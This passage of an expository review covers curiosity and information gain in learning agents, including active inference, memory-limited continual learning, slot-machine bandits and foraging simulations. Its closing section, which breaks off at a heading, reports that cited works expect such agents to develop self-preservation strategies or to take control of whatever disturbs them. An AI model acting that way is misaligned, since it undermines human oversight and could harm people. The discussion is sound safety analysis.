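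Adults explored further than either kind of agent without an achievement reward. Children did about as well as the agents trained to seek unfamiliar situations, but covered more of the map. All three quantities went up with the number of achievements in adults, but only entropy and empowerment did in children. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that children tried many actions that had no effect. A useless action adds as much to information gain as a useful one, so a child can score high on it while making little progress.

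The result for adults is new. In a preprint with the same title, Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025) reported consistent links with progress only for entropy and empowerment. There were so few participants that the relation between information gain and progress may not be settled.

People's information gain per action fell from one game to the next, as they used up the easiest things to try, but it stayed higher than any agent's. Entropy rose quickly and then levelled off, while empowerment kept rising steadily. The researchers suggest that agents might explore better if they sought variety first and control later. But part of the steady rise in empowerment may come from how they calculated it. They added it up over all situations and gave low values to those the player had not explored, so the total tends to rise as a player tries more things.

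The study cannot show that any of these quantities caused people to explore, since it only compares them with what people did. The researchers also did not train an agent to seek empowerment, because calculating it at this scale takes too much computing power.

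## Agents with limited memory

An agent that forgets can keep learning for ever, even in a fixed world with few facts. In an extreme case described earlier, the experimenters reset an agent's beliefs on every trial, and it kept probing the same gate indefinitely. A small memory has a similar but milder effect.

Suppose a world consists of 1,000 yes-or-no facts that never change, and an agent can store only ten answers. At each step it looks up an answer it does not have stored and replaces an old one with it. Each look-up gives 0.69 nats of information, so after a million steps the agent has gained a total of 693,000 nats. But the whole world contains only 693 nats, and the agent never holds more than 6.9 of them.

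This does not violate the entropy bound, because the bound counts what each observation adds to the whole history. Someone who kept complete notes would gain 693 nats and then nothing more. The agent can compare a new answer only with what it remembers. If *Z* stands for the facts, *O* for an observation and *M* for the agent's memory, then at each step

$$\text{change in knowledge held} = I(Z; O_t \mid M_{t-1}) - I(Z; M_{t-1}, O_t \mid M_t)$$

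The first term is the information gain, and the second is what the agent discards when it updates its memory. Once the memory is full, the two are equal.

### When overwriting pays

In 2024 Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton gave the name "big world hypothesis" to the idea that the world is much bigger than any agent in it. An agent in such a world may be unable to store the best fixed solution, and should keep adjusting an approximate one. *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Marklund and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an agent that predicts electricity prices in a world with two seasons, each with its own fixed pattern. An agent with enough memory can learn both patterns and then stop learning, but one with room for only one pattern has to relearn each when its season returns, as if the world had changed.

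Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues (2024), in *The Need for a Big World Simulator*, turn this into a definition. A world is nonstationary for a particular agent if

$$\limsup_{t\to\infty}\, I(X_{t+1};\, X_{t+2:\infty} \mid U_t) > 0$$

Here *X* is what the agent observes and *U* is everything it remembers. The condition means that new observations keep giving the agent information it doesn't already have about the future. For an agent that remembers its whole history, the same quantity may be zero.

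A world can meet this condition and still give the agent no reason to keep learning. If someone quizzes our agent on a random fact at each step, any ten answers are as useful as any other ten, so the agent loses nothing by keeping the ones it has. Kumar and colleagues make an exception for such cases, where every part of the past is equally informative about the future.

Overwriting helps when the facts needed now will be needed again soon. Suppose the 1,000 facts belong to 100 topics of ten facts each. The quiz stays on one topic for 100 questions, each about a random one of its ten facts, and then moves to the next topic in a fixed order that the agent knows. The agent answers each question and then sees the correct answer. If it always keeps the same ten facts, it is right 50.5% of the time. If it replaces them with the facts of each new topic, it has to guess only the first time a fact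 comes up in each run of 100 questions, and it is right 95% of the time.

The 2024 paper proves that the prediction error caused by limited memory is the sum of forgetting and implasticity. Forgetting is useful information that the agent had and discarded, and implasticity is useful information that it observed but did not take in. The agent that overwrites loses 0.069 nats per question, all through forgetting, while the agent that keeps its first ten facts loses 0.69 nats, all through implasticity.

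### Relearning as upkeep

Each time the overwriting agent relearns a topic, it gains information because its uncertainty about that topic falls. But it forgets another topic to make room, so over a long run relearning only maintains its total knowledge. The agent that tracks a drifting temperature is in a similar position, except that its knowledge goes out of date as the temperature changes, while the overwriting agent discards knowledge that is still correct.

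Relearning what was forgotten can take up little of an agent's time. In their 2023 monograph, Kumar and colleagues describe a software engineer who has forgotten a programming language and spends a few days relearning it for a project, which hardly matters when the project lasts a year. In the quiz, if each topic lasted for 1,000 questions instead of 100, the agent would be right 99.5% of the time and its information gain would fall to 0.007 nats per question.

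Forgetting renews an agent's curiosity only if it also makes the agent's beliefs less certain. If an active inference agent's counts shrank by 1% at every step, instead of only growing, their total would level off at about 100. The agent would then keep expecting to gain about 0.005 nats of information from each flip of a coin with a fixed bias, because it would always believe it had seen only about 100 flips.

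### Dividing a small memory

Wen, Precup and colleagues (2025), in *Capacity-Constrained Continual Learning*, work out what an agent should remember when it cannot remember everything. Their agent estimates several hidden quantities from noisy measurements and may retain at most *B* nats of information about its past observations. For unrelated quantities, let *λ_i* be the variance of the estimate of quantity *i* that an agent with unlimited memory would make. A large *λ_i* means that the record has a lot to say about that quantity. The best share of memory for it is

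$$B_i = \max\left(0,\ \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{\lambda_i}{D}\right)$$

where the agent sets the level *D* so that the shares add up to *B*.

Suppose there are three quantities with variances of 16, 4 and 1, and the agent has 1.39 nats of memory. Then *D* is 2. The first quantity gets 1.04 nats, the second gets 0.35 and the third gets none. Limited memory adds squared errors of 2, 2 and 1, or 5 in total, compared with 8.3 if the agent divided its memory equally. Unless it has more than 2.08 nats, the agent should remember nothing about the third quantity. It could gain information by measuring that quantity at every step, but it would have no memory left to store the result.

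The formula assumes that the agent can go back to its full record whenever it updates its memory. Wen and colleagues give a condition under which an agent that sees each measurement only once can do equally well, and prove that the condition always holds for a single quantity. The result therefore applies to a fixed temperature. If the initial uncertainty and the noise both have a variance of 1, an agent with *B* nats of memory is left with a variance of *e*^(−2*B*) after many measurements, and each new measurement offers it ½ ln(1 + *e*^(−2*B*)) nats.

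| Memory (nats) | Remaining variance | Gain on offer from each measurement (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.135 | 0.063 |
| 2 | 0.018 | 0.009 |
| 3 | 0.0025 | 0.0012 |
| Unlimited | Tends to zero | Tends to zero |

The available information gain persists at any finite memory size, but the agent cannot use it. Its estimate is already as good as its memory allows, so it could take in a new measurement only by discarding something equally useful. An agent that valued information gain without considering what it could retain would keep measuring anyway.

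### Whether more memory would end it

In the quiz, more memory does end the relearning. The next table assumes that when an agent with room for several topics needs one that is not in memory, it overwrites the topic it has just finished, because that topic will take the longest to come up again.

| Room for | Correct guesses | Long-run gain per question (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 facts | 95% | 0.069 |
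| 100 facts | 95.5% | 0.063 |
| 500 facts | 97.5% | 0.035 |
| 900 facts | 99.5% | 0.007 |
| 1,000 facts | 100% | 0 |

An agent with room for all 1,000 facts learns them in one round of 10,000 questions and gains nothing afterwards. Kumar and colleagues would not call this a big world. In their 2024 paper they ask that more capacity should always bring a substantial improvement, with the lowest possible error falling as a power of the agent's capacity:

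$$\text{error} \propto \frac{1}{c^{k}}$$

If *k* is 1, multiplying an agent's capacity by ten cuts its error to a tenth, whatever its original size. They also want the best agent of any finite size to never stop learning.

The second requirement does not follow from the first, as the endless text of the Santa Fe process shows. With *α* = 2, a reader who remembers the 100 most common facts meets an unfamiliar one in about 0.6% of statements, and a reader who remembers 1,000 meets one in about 0.06%. More memory always helps, and the rate of unfamiliar facts falls in proportion. But because each statement's fact is drawn independently, the best use of a limited memory is to keep the most common facts and never replace them. The information gain available to the reader with 100 facts stays at about 0.004 nats per statement for ever, but that reader does best not to pursue it.

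Kumar and colleagues also tested neural networks on a small simulated world, a row of 32 cells that are each on or off. A fixed rule called Rule 110 sets each cell's next value from its current value and those of its two neighbours. Each network saw 16 of the cells and had to predict their values up to 16 steps ahead. For the longer predictions, doubling the network's size roughly halved its error. This improvement cannot continue indefinitely because, as the researchers note, an agent with unlimited capacity could learn the whole simulation from its history. Some of the networks also stopped learning while there was still more to learn, because of a common training fault called loss of plasticity.

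A network's size is also a poor guide to how much it can remember. The 2023 monograph points out that large networks typically use only a fraction of their storage to retain information from data, because much of the rest makes training easier.

### Agents that never settle

*A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2023) defines endless learning by what an agent does instead of what it knows. It starts from a set of fixed policies, called a basis, such as the policies given by every possible setting of a neural network's weights. Any agent can then be described as switching between policies in some basis, and it learns continually if it never settles on one of them. A problem counts as continual reinforcement learning if all the best agents for it learn continually.

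In one example, an agent moves through one of ten mazes with different walls and rewards. Each step has a 0.1% chance of replacing the current maze with another, and the agent cannot see which maze it is in. Every policy in the basis takes a random action 15% of the time and otherwise the action it rates highest. No single policy suits all ten mazes, so the best agents have to keep switching policies. Over 250 runs, an agent that adjusted its estimates at a constant rate received more reward on average than one whose rate of adjustment shrank to zero.

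Whether a problem counts as continual depends on the choice of basis. Abel and colleagues prove that, outside a special case, there is always another basis for which the same problem is not continual. For example, if the basis included policies that infer the active maze from recent rewards, one of those might be best and the agent could settle on it. They argue that the basis is not arbitrary in practice, because limits on memory and computation determine which policies a designer can use. *Position* (2026) adds that whether a problem is continual also depends on the learning rule.

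The definition covers more than lasting information gain. An agent that alternates between two policies on a fixed schedule never settles on either, but it doesn't have to learn anything.

### An agent inside its own world

So far the limit on memory has been a number that someone chose. A physical agent's memory has a more basic limit because the agent is part of its world and so must be smaller than it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) concludes that a Bayesian agent inside its world cannot store even one complete and accurate hypothesis about it. The entropy bound is then no longer guaranteed for the actual world, because the guarantee required the true hypothesis to be on the agent's list.

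*The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) builds a theory of continual learning on this idea. The agent is a finite patch of an infinite world. The world follows the same local rule everywhere and can run any computer program. One such world is Conway's Game of Life, an endless grid where each cell's next colour, black or white, depends on its current colour and those of its eight neighbours. The patch receives inputs from the cells around it. Its size limits what it can remember and compute, and it remains smaller than the world however large it is made.

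They propose that such an agent should seek interactivity. Let *b* be the agent's behaviour, meaning its inputs and outputs, and let *K* be the length of the shortest program that produces a given sequence. Then

$$\text{interactivity} = K(b_{\text{future}}) - K(b_{\text{future}} \mid b_{\text{past}})$$

This measure is high when an agent's future behaviour is complex but predictable from its past. An agent that always does the same thing scores almost nothing, and so does one that acts at random, because its past doesn't help predict its future. An agent that keeps repeating a random pattern of 1,000 bits scores about 1,000 bits, since the pattern takes about 1,000 bits to describe from scratch but very few to copy from the past.

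#### Why stopping is a mistake for this agent

Lewandowski and colleagues prove that the highest interactivity an agent can reach grows with its capacity, and that an agent seeking interactivity does worse if it stops learning. The second result applies only to agents with this goal, and much of it follows from how they define the terms. In the general version, an agent counts as having stopped learning only when its entire internal state stops changing. Even the agent with the repeating pattern is still learning by this definition, because it has to keep track of its place in the pattern.

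Since *K* is uncomputable, they use prediction errors in its place. The agent has a predictor of its own future behaviour, and the calculation has three steps:

1. Roll out the next *T* steps of behaviour under the current policy.
2. Add up the squared prediction errors of a frozen copy of the predictor, and of a copy that keeps learning along the way.
3. Subtract the second total from the first.

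The agent adjusts its policy to make the difference large, so it looks for behaviour that it cannot yet predict but can quickly learn to predict. If the predictor stops learning, the two copies are identical and the score is zero. If the policy stops changing, the predictor can learn to predict its behaviour, and the score falls.

The agent therefore creates its own nonstationarity. Each time the predictor learns the current behaviour, the agent has a reason to change it, which gives the predictor a new target. This requires neither drift in the environment nor a large supply of facts.

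#### An experiment without an environment

To test this, the researchers removed the outside world, so the agent observed only its own previous action, a list of 1,000 numbers. It had a linear predictor and chose each action by looking ten steps ahead. The researchers compared two kinds of policy network with up to four layers. One used ReLU units, a standard nonlinear component of neural networks, and the other was linear throughout.

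The linear networks sustained their interactivity. Their actions formed a slowly changing wave that a fixed linear predictor could predict briefly, but only a predictor that kept learning could predict for longer. Adding layers raised the score considerably, while widening them raised it only a little. The ReLU networks' scores collapsed, and their actions showed no predictable pattern. Part of this difference may come from the training method. Looking ten steps ahead through four layers is like training a 40-layer network, which the researchers say can cause instability.

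The experiment shows that an agent can keep itself learning with nothing outside it to learn about. It learns to predict behaviour that it will soon abandon, so a high score need not mean that it is accumulating knowledge. Lewandowski and colleagues say that interactivity, unlike curiosity based on information gain, does not aim at an accurate model of the world. They also contrast it with active inference, which they describe as favouring highly predictable states. Their description leaves out epistemic value, but the two still differ because interactivity also rewards the agent for changing what it is learning about.

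## When curiosity outweighs preferences

An active inference agent trades information against preferences at a fixed rate, so even a lasting information gain leads it to explore only if the extra information exceeds the expected loss on its preferences. Suppose an action offers an extra 0.05 nats of information (the steady gain from the drifting room temperature) and a wrong answer is 8 nats worse than a right one, as in the three-ball task. The agent will take the action only if it raises the chance of a wrong answer by less than 0.05/8, or 1 in 160.

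Designers can change this exchange rate by multiplying the information by a curiosity weight, or the preferences by a number called their precision. If the agent always chooses the plan with the highest total, doubling the curiosity weight has the same effect as halving the precision. With a curiosity weight of 10, the agent in the example would accept a risk of 1 in 16.

### The most that one observation can add

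The information from a single observation has a ceiling. If *O* is an observation with *K* possible values and *H* is everything the agent is unsure about, then

$$I(H;O) = \mathrm{Ent}(O) - \mathrm{Ent}(O \mid H) \le \mathrm{Ent}(O) \le \ln K$$

This is why a right-or-wrong answer gives at most 0.69 nats of information. A third possible answer raises the limit to 1.10 nats. The limit applies to the total information gained about states, parameters and structure, as long as the agent does not count the same information twice. To outweigh a guaranteed loss of 8 nats, an observation would need at least 2,981 possible values.

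Preferences have no such limit. An outcome with a preference probability of one in a million is 13.8 nats worse than one with a probability near 1, and a designer can make the gap as large as they like by choosing a smaller probability.

The ceiling on information gain is low only when observations are simple. A black-and-white image of 10 by 10 pixels has 2^100 possible values, which raises the ceiling to 69 nats. Penalties also count for less when they are unlikely. An action with a 1% chance of losing 8 nats loses only 0.08 nats on average, and a yes-or-no answer can provide up to 0.69 nats. Such an answer could therefore justify a 1% risk of any penalty below 69 nats.

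### When a small gain decides

An agent that plans far ahead adds up the gains from many steps. Suppose it must accept a one-time loss of 8 nats to reach a place where it can learn something at every later step. The table compares two such places.

| Steps planned | Drifting temperature (nats) | Coin already flipped 100 times (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 160 | 8 | 0.47 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 1.2 |
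| 1,000,000 | 50,000 | 4.6 |

Temperature readings make up for the loss after 160 steps, whereas the coin would need about 900 million flips. Discounting can reverse the result for temperature. If each step counts 99% as much as the one before, all future readings together are worth only 5 nats and the agent stays away. If each step counts 99.9% as much, they are worth 50 nats and the agent goes.

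Small information gains also determine the choice when an agent prefers its options equally, as when the three-ball agent looks at a ball that has no bearing on the answer. If one of two equally preferred rooms offers 0.05 nats more information, an agent that takes the best plan every time will choose that room. Many active inference agents instead choose at random, with probabilities proportional to *e*^(−*dG*), where *G* is the expected free energy of a plan and a higher *d* makes the agent choose the better plan more consistently. Such an agent would choose the more informative room 51% of the time with *d* = 1 and 62% of the time with *d* = 10.

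Sometimes an agent can keep gaining information without giving up what it prefers. If the thermometer hangs in the room where the agent already prefers to be, the agent gains 0.05 nats per step by staying there. Its information gain never runs out, but to an observer the agent seems to have stopped exploring.

### Slot machines that stay the same and slot machines that switch

Whether this kind of curiosity helps an agent earn reward depends on whether the world changes. Marković, Stojić and colleagues (2021) tested this in *An empirical evaluation of active inference in multi-armed bandits*, using 10 to 80 simulated slot machines. One machine paid out 55%, 60% or 70% of the time, depending on the test, and the others paid out 50% of the time. In the stationary version, the same machine was always the best. In the switching version, each trial had a 0.5% to 4% chance of making another machine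 the best.

Their active inference agent chooses the machine with the highest value of

$$2\lambda\mu + \frac{1}{2\nu}$$

where *μ* is the machine's estimated chance of paying out, *ν* is its total count and *λ* is the precision of the preferences. The first term is the preference for reward and the second is the approximate information gain. With *λ* = 0.1, a payout is 0.2 nats better than no payout, so a difference of 10 percentage points between two machines is worth 0.02 nats. The information gain from a machine falls to that level when its count reaches 25.

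The researchers compared this agent with two standard methods, using 1,000 simulated runs of each. One was a version of Thompson sampling. The other was Bayesian UCB, which scores each machine by an optimistic estimate of its payout rate and becomes more optimistic over time.

#### Too little curiosity in a fixed world

In the stationary version, active inference did better than both methods at first. With ten machines, it lost this lead after about 10,000 trials, and its total shortfall then grew faster than the best possible rate, which is logarithmic in time. Marković and colleagues traced this to a minority of runs in which the agent had become confident in the wrong machine and stayed with it.

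The formula shows how this can happen. With *λ* = 0.1, the score of a machine that pays half the time settles at 0.1. Suppose the best machine has an unlucky start, and after a count of 30 its estimated chance of paying out is only 40%, which gives it a score of 0.08 + 0.017, or 0.097. If the agent then keeps playing one of the other machines, the best machine's score stays at 0.097, because its count and estimate change only when the agent plays it. Bayesian UCB avoids this because its optimism grows over time, so it eventually returns to machines it has neglected.

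Even a few such runs raise the average loss a lot over a long time. If the best machine pays out 60% of the time, an agent stuck on a machine that pays out 50% of the time loses 100,000 payouts in a million trials. A method with the best long-run rate would lose roughly 600. If one agent in a hundred gets stuck, that adds 1,000 to the average loss, which is more than the efficient method loses in total.

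The best value of *λ* fell as the number of trials grew, so agents did best with relatively more curiosity in longer runs. The researchers tried changing *λ* with the logarithm of time, and also letting the agent learn it, but neither gave the best long-run rate.

#### Curiosity that change renews

In the switching version with a fixed difference between the machines, active inference did better than both other methods in every condition, though its lead shrank as the task became harder. None of the methods reduced the shortfall per trial to zero, because they had to find the best machine again after each switch.

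The agent's learning rule contributes to this result. After every trial, the agent shrinks all its counts towards their starting value of 2, in proportion to the probability that a switch has just happened. If that probability averages 1% per trial, the count for a machine the agent stops playing falls from 25 to about 10 after 100 trials and 3 after 300. The information available from that machine rises from 0.02 nats to 0.05 and then to 0.16. This gives the agent a growing reason to go back, so an unlucky start no longer rules out a machine for good.

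There are reasons for caution about the size of the advantage. The researchers chose *λ* after comparing the performance of different values, using 0.1 for the stationary task and 0.5 for the switching one, while the other methods had no comparable setting to adjust. All the agents knew the switching probability. In a further test, every switch gave all the machines new random payout rates. With ten machines and switches on 0.5% of trials, Bayesian UCB beat the approximate agent and matched one that computed its information gain exactly.

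Forgetting can help or harm an active inference agent in a changing world. Pancham (2021), in *Discrete state-space active inference in nonstationary environments*, simulated agents crossing a grid in a wind that changed direction in a regular cycle. Discarding all experience from before a certain trial improved their routes if they could reach the goal within one trial. Reducing all counts at a constant rate made the routes worse.

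### How much curiosity is enough

The agents that settled on the wrong machine needed more curiosity, but too much would also have lowered their reward. Li, Parashar and colleagues (2026), in *Curiosity is Knowledge*, prove how large the curiosity weight has to be for an agent to learn the truth and choose well. Their agent takes the action *x* with the highest value of

$$\beta\, I(x) - \mathbb{E}\,[h \mid x]$$

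where *I* is the expected information gain, *β* is the curiosity weight and *h* is a penalty of zero or more for undesirable outcomes. The weight is sufficient if, at every step, at least one action offers weighted information that is at least as large as its expected penalty.

Their first theorem concerns a list of separate hypotheses with a finite starting entropy Ent₀. To bring the expected probability of all the wrong hypotheses down to *ε*, it is enough to run for

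$$T \ge \frac{\beta_{\max}\,\mathrm{Ent}_0}{A\,\varepsilon}$$

steps. Here *β*_max is the largest weight the agent uses, and *A* is the least amount by which the penalty predicted by the wrong hypotheses, on average, exceeds the penalty predicted by the true one. With eight equally likely hypotheses, a weight of 2 and *A* = 0.5, the formula gives about 166 steps for *ε* = 5%.

The proof relies on the entropy bound.

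1. At least one action has a total of zero or more, so the action the agent takes does too. Its expected penalty is therefore at most *β* times its information gain.
2. The information gains add up to at most Ent₀, so the expected penalties add up to at most *β*_max × Ent₀.
3. The expected penalty at each step is at least *A* times the probability still on wrong hypotheses.
4. Those probabilities therefore have a finite sum, and their average over *T* steps falls at least as fast as 1/*T*.

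This argument guarantees that the probability was at most *ε* at some step up to *T*. Like the entropy bound, it holds only on average, so for a particular true hypothesis out of eight, a safe number of steps would be eight times as large.

The condition on *A* is demanding because it requires an action to look better under the true hypothesis than under the alternatives. If the wrong hypotheses make an action look less harmful than it is, *A* is negative and the theorem does not apply. In one of the researchers' simulations with a negative *A*, learning stalled.

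#### What the regret bound promises

The second theorem of Li and colleagues covers an unknown function described by a Gaussian process. It assumes a smooth measure of regret, sufficient curiosity, and a penalty *h* that differs from the true regret by at most *B_t* at step *t*. With high probability, the total regret after *T* steps is then at most

$$\beta_{\max}\,\gamma_T + c\,\sqrt{T\,\gamma_T} + \sum_{t=1}^{T} B_t$$

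where *γ_T* is the maximum information gain and *c* is a factor that grows slowly, if at all.

The researchers call this bounded regret, but the bound grows with time. For the two-dimensional Matérn function with *ν* = 1.5, *γ_T* grows like *T* to the power 0.4, so the second term grows like *T* to the power 0.7. If the errors *B_t* shrink to zero, the average regret per step still tends to zero.

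Both theorems assume a world that stays the same. In the first, the same hypothesis is true throughout. A drifting world could count as a single hypothesis about the whole future path, but the entropy of such paths has no limit, which violates the first condition. In the second theorem, a drifting function would make *γ_T* grow in proportion to *T*, so the bound would no longer guarantee that average regret falls. Li and colleagues warn that the guarantees can degrade when the environment changes.

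Their simulations support using a weight that is just large enough. They tried weights of 0.3, 1, 3 and 6 on a simple one-dimensional function. Among the weights that were large enough, smaller ones gave less regret because the agent spent fewer steps gathering information it did not need.

### A weight that falls as beliefs settle

The right amount of curiosity varies so much between tasks that it is hard to choose one fixed weight for it. In a companion paper, *Pragmatic Curiosity*, Li, Parashar and colleagues (2026) tested three simulated tasks in which an agent takes sensor readings before deciding. The best fixed weight was 0.1 when the agent had to find a source and send a response team. It was 0 when errors in some places mattered more than in others. It was 5 when the agent had to decide which of several suspected sources to repair, some of which were weak and unlikely but damaging.

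The researchers therefore let the weight change during the task:

$$\beta_t = k \times \frac{U_t - U^*}{U_0 - U^*} \times \left(\text{typical penalty per nat}\right)$$

*U_t* is the agent's current uncertainty, *U*₀ is its initial uncertainty, *U*\* is the level at which the agent should be satisfied, and *k* is a constant. The last factor compares expected penalty with information gain across the available actions. Preset limits keep the weight from becoming too large or too small. Across the tested settings, this schedule came within 5% of the best result 44% of the time, compared with 20% for fixed weights.

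As information becomes scarce, the penalty per nat grows, so the last factor rises while the uncertainty factor falls. For a coin-like unknown with a constant penalty and uncertainty measured by variance, the two changes would roughly cancel until the weight reached one of its limits.

In a drifting world, the result depends on *U*\*. Suppose the agent measures uncertainty by the variance of its temperature estimate, which starts at 1 and settles at 0.095. If the designer sets *U*\* to zero, the uncertainty factor falls to 9.5% of its initial value and stays there. If the designer sets it to 0.095 because measuring can't bring the variance any lower, the factor falls to zero and the agent's curiosity ends, even though each reading still provides 0.05 nats of information about the temperature.

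### Curious agents that stay by their food

When information and reward come from the same place, lasting information gain can keep an agent there. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026), in *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, simulated an agent on a 5-by-5 grid with food sources in two opposite corners. At each step, a full source had a 20% chance of becoming empty, and an empty one had a 20% chance of refilling. The agent had to stand on a source to see whether it held food. It used one unit of energy per step, gained 15 from food, could store up to 30, and died when its energy reached zero.

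The agents that chose most consistently settled at one source and stayed there, although the food at both kept changing. Staying gains more information than switching. An agent that keeps looking at the same source gains 0.50 nats per step, because the source may have changed since the last look. The other source offers 0.69 nats after a long absence, but reaching it takes eight steps in which the agent learns nothing, while staying for those eight steps yields 4 nats.

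Mylonas and Moreno-Bote varied how consistently their agent took the better plan, using the number *d* introduced above.

| Value of *d* | Average survival (steps) | Use of the two sources |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 539 | Visits both in most lives |
| 2.5 | Longer | Reaches the second source in 5% of lives |
| 10 | 4,883 | Spends 99.8% of its time at one |

They also built an agent that seeks only a wide range of possible future actions, not food or information. It avoids starving because a dead agent has no actions left. It travelled between the sources 13.3 times per thousand steps, compared with 3.8 for an active inference agent that lived about as long.

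The result does not isolate the effect of information gain. The agent's preferences concern its position and energy rather than what it sees, so expected free energy written as risk plus ambiguity no longer exactly equals information gain plus preference. The agent's formula adds a penalty of 0.69 nats for each step away from a source, however much the agent already knows, and would do so even if the food never changed. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote also expect an active inference agent to explore more widely in a richer world, where its uncertainty is spread over many places.

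#### Setting the price of death

The same simulation shows how much the agent's behavior depends on the size of its preferences. The researchers gave having no energy a preference probability of one in a million, which is a penalty of 13.8 nats per step. A dead agent stays dead, and each step counts 99% as much as the one before, so the total penalty for death should be 1,382 nats. With this penalty, the agent became very cautious. It lived far longer but used a much smaller part of the grid.

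With a penalty of zero, the agent rated being nearly dead above being well fed unless *d* was high. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote used a penalty of 100 nats for their main results, which let the agent both survive and explore. When *d* was high, the penalty made almost no difference.

### Foraging through changing seasons

An agent may also look for information because it will need it later, even if its formula gives information no value of its own. A task in *Sophisticated Learning* (Hodson, Grimbly and colleagues, 2023) separates this motive from valuing information for its own sake better than most tasks do. An agent on a 10-by-10 grid needs food, water and sleep, and their locations depend on the season. At each step, there is a 5% chance that the next season begins. The agent can see the season only from a hill in the middle of the grid. It knows how the seasons change but has to learn where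 each resource is in each season.

The hill is a lasting source of information. If the agent learns nothing about the season elsewhere, a look is worth 0.20 nats one step after the last visit, 0.91 after ten steps, and never more than ln 4 (1.39) nats. The preferences involve much larger numbers. An empty cell scores −1, a resource scores the number of steps since the agent last had it, and running out of anything scores −500. At full weight, finding food after ten steps without it is 11 nats better than finding an empty cell.

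Knowing the season is valuable mostly because it helps the agent find resources. When Hodson and colleagues gave agents complete knowledge of the seasons and resources, even reinforcement learning agents, whose only aim was reward, often went to the hill first. These agents also survived longer than active inference agents. The researchers think this is because the active inference agents went to the hill more often than they needed to, just for the information. They could keep gaining information about the season, and pursuing it took time away from finding food.

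Curiosity helped when the agents had to learn the locations. The researchers compared four agents over 120 successive lives of up to 100 steps, with up to 2,000 repetitions. Sophisticated inference is a form of active inference in which an agent plans several steps ahead by simulating what it might observe and how it would then update its beliefs about the current state. In sophisticated learning, the agent also simulates how each observation would change its model.

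| Agent | Average survival in the 40th life (steps) |
|---|---|
| Sophisticated learning | 40.8 |
| Sophisticated inference | 37.7 |
| Bayesian reinforcement learning | 30.3 |
| The same, with a bonus for exploring | 27.6 |

The exploration bonus did not help because it treated the hill like any other unvisited cell. The sophisticated learning agent often went to the hill just after finding a resource, to work out which season the resource belonged to. Hodson and colleagues designed the task to bring out such advantages, so the results may not carry over to other tasks.

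The weight on preferences controlled how long the active inference agents spent on the hill. In one simulation with a high weight, the agents knew where everything was but not how the seasons changed. They ignored the hill at first and tried to infer the season by going straight to places where they might find a resource. When the researchers let agents survive for 30 steps without a resource, all of them started by guessing, because a wrong guess was no longer dangerous.

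An agent that tracks food well can still do badly if it has no preference for food. *Information Maximization Fails to Maximize Expected Utility in a Simple Foraging Model* (2010) simulates a creature searching for a food source that moves at random. A creature that seeks only to reduce its uncertainty about the source's location does not achieve the highest expected utility, because the best place to learn where the food is may not be the best place to eat. The study also describes a hybrid strategy, in which the creature seeks information until it finds the source and then tries to stay with it, even if the creature becomes less certain where the source will go next.

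### Leaving when learning slows

All these agents weigh information against another goal. Human infants may instead compare one source of information with others. *Curiosity shapes brain-like architectures and functions* (Bownds, 2026) reproduces the abstract of a study by Francesco Poli and colleagues of 275 infants aged 8 to 15 months. According to the news site Infobae, the researchers tracked the infants' eyes as they watched coloured shapes appear on a screen in positions that followed learnable patterns. Each infant looked away when its rate of learning fell below its own average.

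The average presumably has to include more than the current pattern. For a coin-like unknown, the learner gains less from each observation than from the one before, so the latest gain is below the average for that unknown from the second observation onward. A learner that used only this average would leave almost at once. If the average covers everything the learner has watched recently, the rule compares staying with moving on. A learner that usually gains 0.02 nats per observation would leave a coin after about 25 flips, when its expected gain falls below that level.

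The infants' rule determines when a learner switches to something else, but not when it stops being curious altogether. If every pattern became ten times less informative, the learner's average would also fall to a tenth, so it would watch each pattern for as long as before. An active inference agent with a fixed threshold, such as 0.01 nats, would watch for less time or stop altogether.

Such a learner would not necessarily keep watching a source of persistent information gain either. If a drifting quantity yielded 0.05 nats per look, the learner would keep watching if its average gain elsewhere was 0.02 nats per look and leave if that average was 0.1.

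Poli and colleagues trained artificial neural networks on 20 tasks and built a similar rule into some of them. These curious networks switched tasks when their learning fell below a threshold, while the others switched at random. Both kinds mastered the training tasks, but the curious ones did better on new tasks. Alireza Modirshanechi of the University of Göttingen, who commented on the work for the news report, said it remained to be tested whether the less curious networks would develop similar features with much more training. Poli thought this less likely, because the two kinds had done about equally well on the basic tasks.

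## What lasting curiosity means for safety claims

Someone might expect an active inference agent to be safe because it will eventually settle down. The argument has three steps.

1. The agent prefers particular states, such as a temperature near 37 °C, and can satisfy those preferences.
2. Its curiosity fades as it learns.
3. With its preferences satisfied and nothing left to learn, the agent has no reason to do anything new, so it comes to rest near the states it prefers.

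If the designers chose harmless states, an agent resting in them should do little harm. This version of the argument is a reconstruction from parts that several researchers have published, but none of the works discussed here combines them.

### Where the parts come from

*Prior preferences in active inference agents* (2025) describes agents that have goals "in the form of prior preferences" instead of a reward. Such a goal has an end point, because risk, the divergence between predicted and preferred outcomes, cannot fall below zero. If an agent prefers a room to be warm 90% of the time, a plan that keeps it warm 90% of the time has zero risk, while one that keeps it warm 99% of the time has a risk of 0.07 nats. By contrast, an agent rewarded for every paperclip it makes could always gain by making another.

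*Active inference and epistemic value* (2015) claims that curiosity fades: agents seek information "until there is no further information gain" and then act on their preferences. In *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents*, Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues (2024) make the more modest claim that the drive to reduce ambiguity "initially dominates" in a new environment, until the agent knows enough to pursue its preferences effectively.

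*A Framework for Inherently Safer AGI through Language-Mediated Active Inference* (Wen, 2025) connects these ideas with safety most directly. It proposes a system of agents that use a large language model to express their beliefs and preferences in words, and presents active inference as a basis for "intrinsically safe" AI, partly because minimising surprise resembles a natural aversion to risk. But Wen also values curiosity in open-ended environments, where information is least likely to run out, and expects the agents to develop strategies for managing resources and preserving themselves. To contain these strategies, Wen would make the agents state such goals in plain language and keep records that people can audit. Wen describes all these predictions as hypothetical.

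A post on the AI Alignment Forum, *Active Inference as a formalisation of instrumental convergence*, suggests the opposite. Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different goals will seek the same means, such as resources and security. The post describes active inference agents as trying to counteract surprises, for example by placing themselves in a predictable environment they prefer. An agent could do this by withdrawing to a quiet room, but also by taking control of whatever might disturb it.

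### A satisfied agent can still be curious

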